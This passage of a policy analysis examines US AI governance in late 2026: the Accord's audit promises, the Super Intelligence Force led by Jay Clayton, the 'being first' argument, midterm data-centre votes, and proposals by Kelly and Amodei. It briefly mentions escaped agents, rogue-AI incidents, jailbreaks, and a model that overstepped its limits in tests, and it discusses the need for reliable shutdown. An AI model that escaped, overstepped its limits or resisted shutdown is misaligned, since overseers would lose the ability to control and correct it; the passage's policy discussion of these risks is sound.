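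Existing law might also give the Accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often done so when companies broke public promises about privacy. A company that advertised audits it didn't carry out could face a similar case. Because such a case would punish a false claim about safety, it wouldn't cover an unsafe model whose faults the company had honestly disclosed.

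### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. He uses the term for today's chatbots too, so the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October, deals with AI policy in general.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force and became Trump's new AI czar. Trump named three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

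The Force has to report within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what part the government should play in overseeing it. Its job under the charter also includes reviewing how agencies learn of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and suggesting better responses under powers the government already has. That limit fits the administration's preference for using existing law, but it could rule out some of the best remedies. For example, if no agency now has the power to make a company report an escaped agent, the Force would have to ask Congress for that power.

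Its members do have useful powers. Ferguson has said the FTC is investigating AI companies over alleged rogue-AI incidents, according to Townhall. His agency also enforces antitrust law, so he could help tell companies which safety agreements they may make. Michael's office oversees DARPA and its AI Forge programme. But none of the leaders Trump named is from CAISSI, the centre that tests models for the government.

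At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted its charter and asked the president's science council to study the control and accountability of AI models, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026) in the conservative outlet RedState. By requesting the study, the Force treated control of AI models as a subject for the government as well as the companies. But Sacks, who co-chairs the council, had just told the companies that they didn't need anyone's permission to be careful, so the study is less likely to call for binding rules.

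### What being first would do for safety

Clayton said the Force's purpose was to ensure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and that the interests of the American people come first. He said that "the risk of not being first is high", because coming second would increase the risks from America's adversaries, and that "being first will better enable us to address those risks".

This reverses the order of the control argument, because Clayton thinks the United States must lead to deal with the risks. His reasoning is strongest for attacks by other countries. If American companies have the best hacking model, they can use it to find and repair flaws in the power grid before a Chinese model exploits them.

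The argument is much weaker for accidents with America's own systems. The country that builds a new kind of AI first is also the first to face its unknown faults, and can't learn from anyone else's mistakes. Its lead helps with those faults only if it uses the extra time to look for them, and Clayton didn't say whether the United States would slow down to do that.

His two aims can also conflict. A company with an unreleased model that would extend the lead but had overstepped its limits in tests would have to choose between using it to stay ahead and holding it back to protect Americans. OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-6.1 Astra and held the model back. The Force could use its February report to say what the government would want a company to do in that position, which would reveal more about its priorities than another promise to lead.

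### What voters objected to

AI was an issue in the midterm elections of 3 November. *It's Time for a Better Vision for American AI Leadership*, an opinion piece by Roark, urges Democrats to offer their own AI policy. It reports that voters favoured tighter restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests across ten states, and cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress.

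These results show that public opposition can slow AI in the United States. Computing power is the strongest part of the American lead, and companies need data centres to turn chips into computing power. The results also make Mowshowitz's warning of a public backlash more credible.

But they are weak evidence that voters wanted better control of AI systems. Opponents of data centres complained about electricity bills, water and farmland, and making a model more obedient doesn't reduce the electricity it uses. The exit poll question covered AI and data centres together, so the results can't separate fear of rogue agents from anger about data centre construction. The places that voted on data centres may also have been the ones where opposition was already strong. Advocates of the control argument can't assume that better alignment would have changed these votes.

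### Other definitions of leadership

After the election, politicians and commentators offered different ideas of what American leadership in AI should mean. Roark's comes closest to the control argument. He writes that leadership must begin with systems that serve human interests, behave as intended and have someone accountable for the harm they do. He wants developers to prove their systems are safe and reliable before anyone uses them in sensitive settings, and says that responsible development will make American leadership "sustainable and worthy of public trust". He gives no evidence that responsible development would also make the United States more competitive. But his argument depends less on that claim than Rosenblatt's does, because he counts lower costs and stronger communities as part of leadership.

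In *The AI Race America Needs to Win*, published in TIME on 4 December, Senator Mark Kelly (2026), an Arizona Democrat, defines the race by its effect on American workers. If there is a race, he writes, "the finish line must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans". China could reach the same goal for its own people without making the United States lose, which is not true of most definitions of winning.

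Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a bill he introduced in September to create a federal trust fund for workers and communities, with money from the companies that gain most from AI. His *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects statements from the bill's supporters. In one, Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, linked the bill to the competition with China, saying the United States could not leave workers behind "if we want to win the global AI competition".

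The ballot results give her some support, since people who expect to lose from AI can vote to obstruct it. Kelly's goal is still separate from control, because a country could share the profits of AI fairly without being able to stop its AI agents, or the reverse.

In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. He also described how good practices spread. He wrote that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. Safety could plausibly bring a commercial advantage this way, but the advantage is in hiring and disappears once competitors copy the practice.

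He also wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If that is true, one of the most safety-minded companies has sometimes lost part of its lead through caution, which counts against the idea that safety always helps a company compete. His account may flatter Anthropic, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company's record is mixed. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic races to superintelligence to set an example, which makes others race too, even though a company in second place could set the same example. That objection could also apply to Clayton's claim about being first, at least where leading means setting standards.

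### Words, institutions and money

The administration adopted part of the control argument's language. In the Accord, Trump signed the statement that companies must make AI that behaves as intended, and the signatories connected this with trust. But Trump, Johnson and Clayton did not define winning as being able to control AI. Johnson spoke of balancing safety and the race, while Trump and Clayton expected winning to make the risks easier to handle. Roark's definition is closer to this, but it comes from an opinion piece. Kelly's bill is about workers.

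The institutional changes are more substantial. By mid-October the government had a body that reported directly to the president, a deadline for recommendations on oversight and a study of model control. Six of the most important companies had promised outside audits. None of this existed at the start of September, and it could become the basis for a law, although the Force only had the power to make recommendations.

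Funding changed little. The companies will pay for the audits they promised, and neither the Accord nor Trump's announcement of the Force included money for research on control. CAISSI's whole budget is less than a hundredth of what Rosenblatt's tenfold increase in alignment researchers might cost. The audits will help only to the extent that there are reliable methods for auditors to check, so the lack of public money matters most for methods that companies neglect, such as reliable shutdown.
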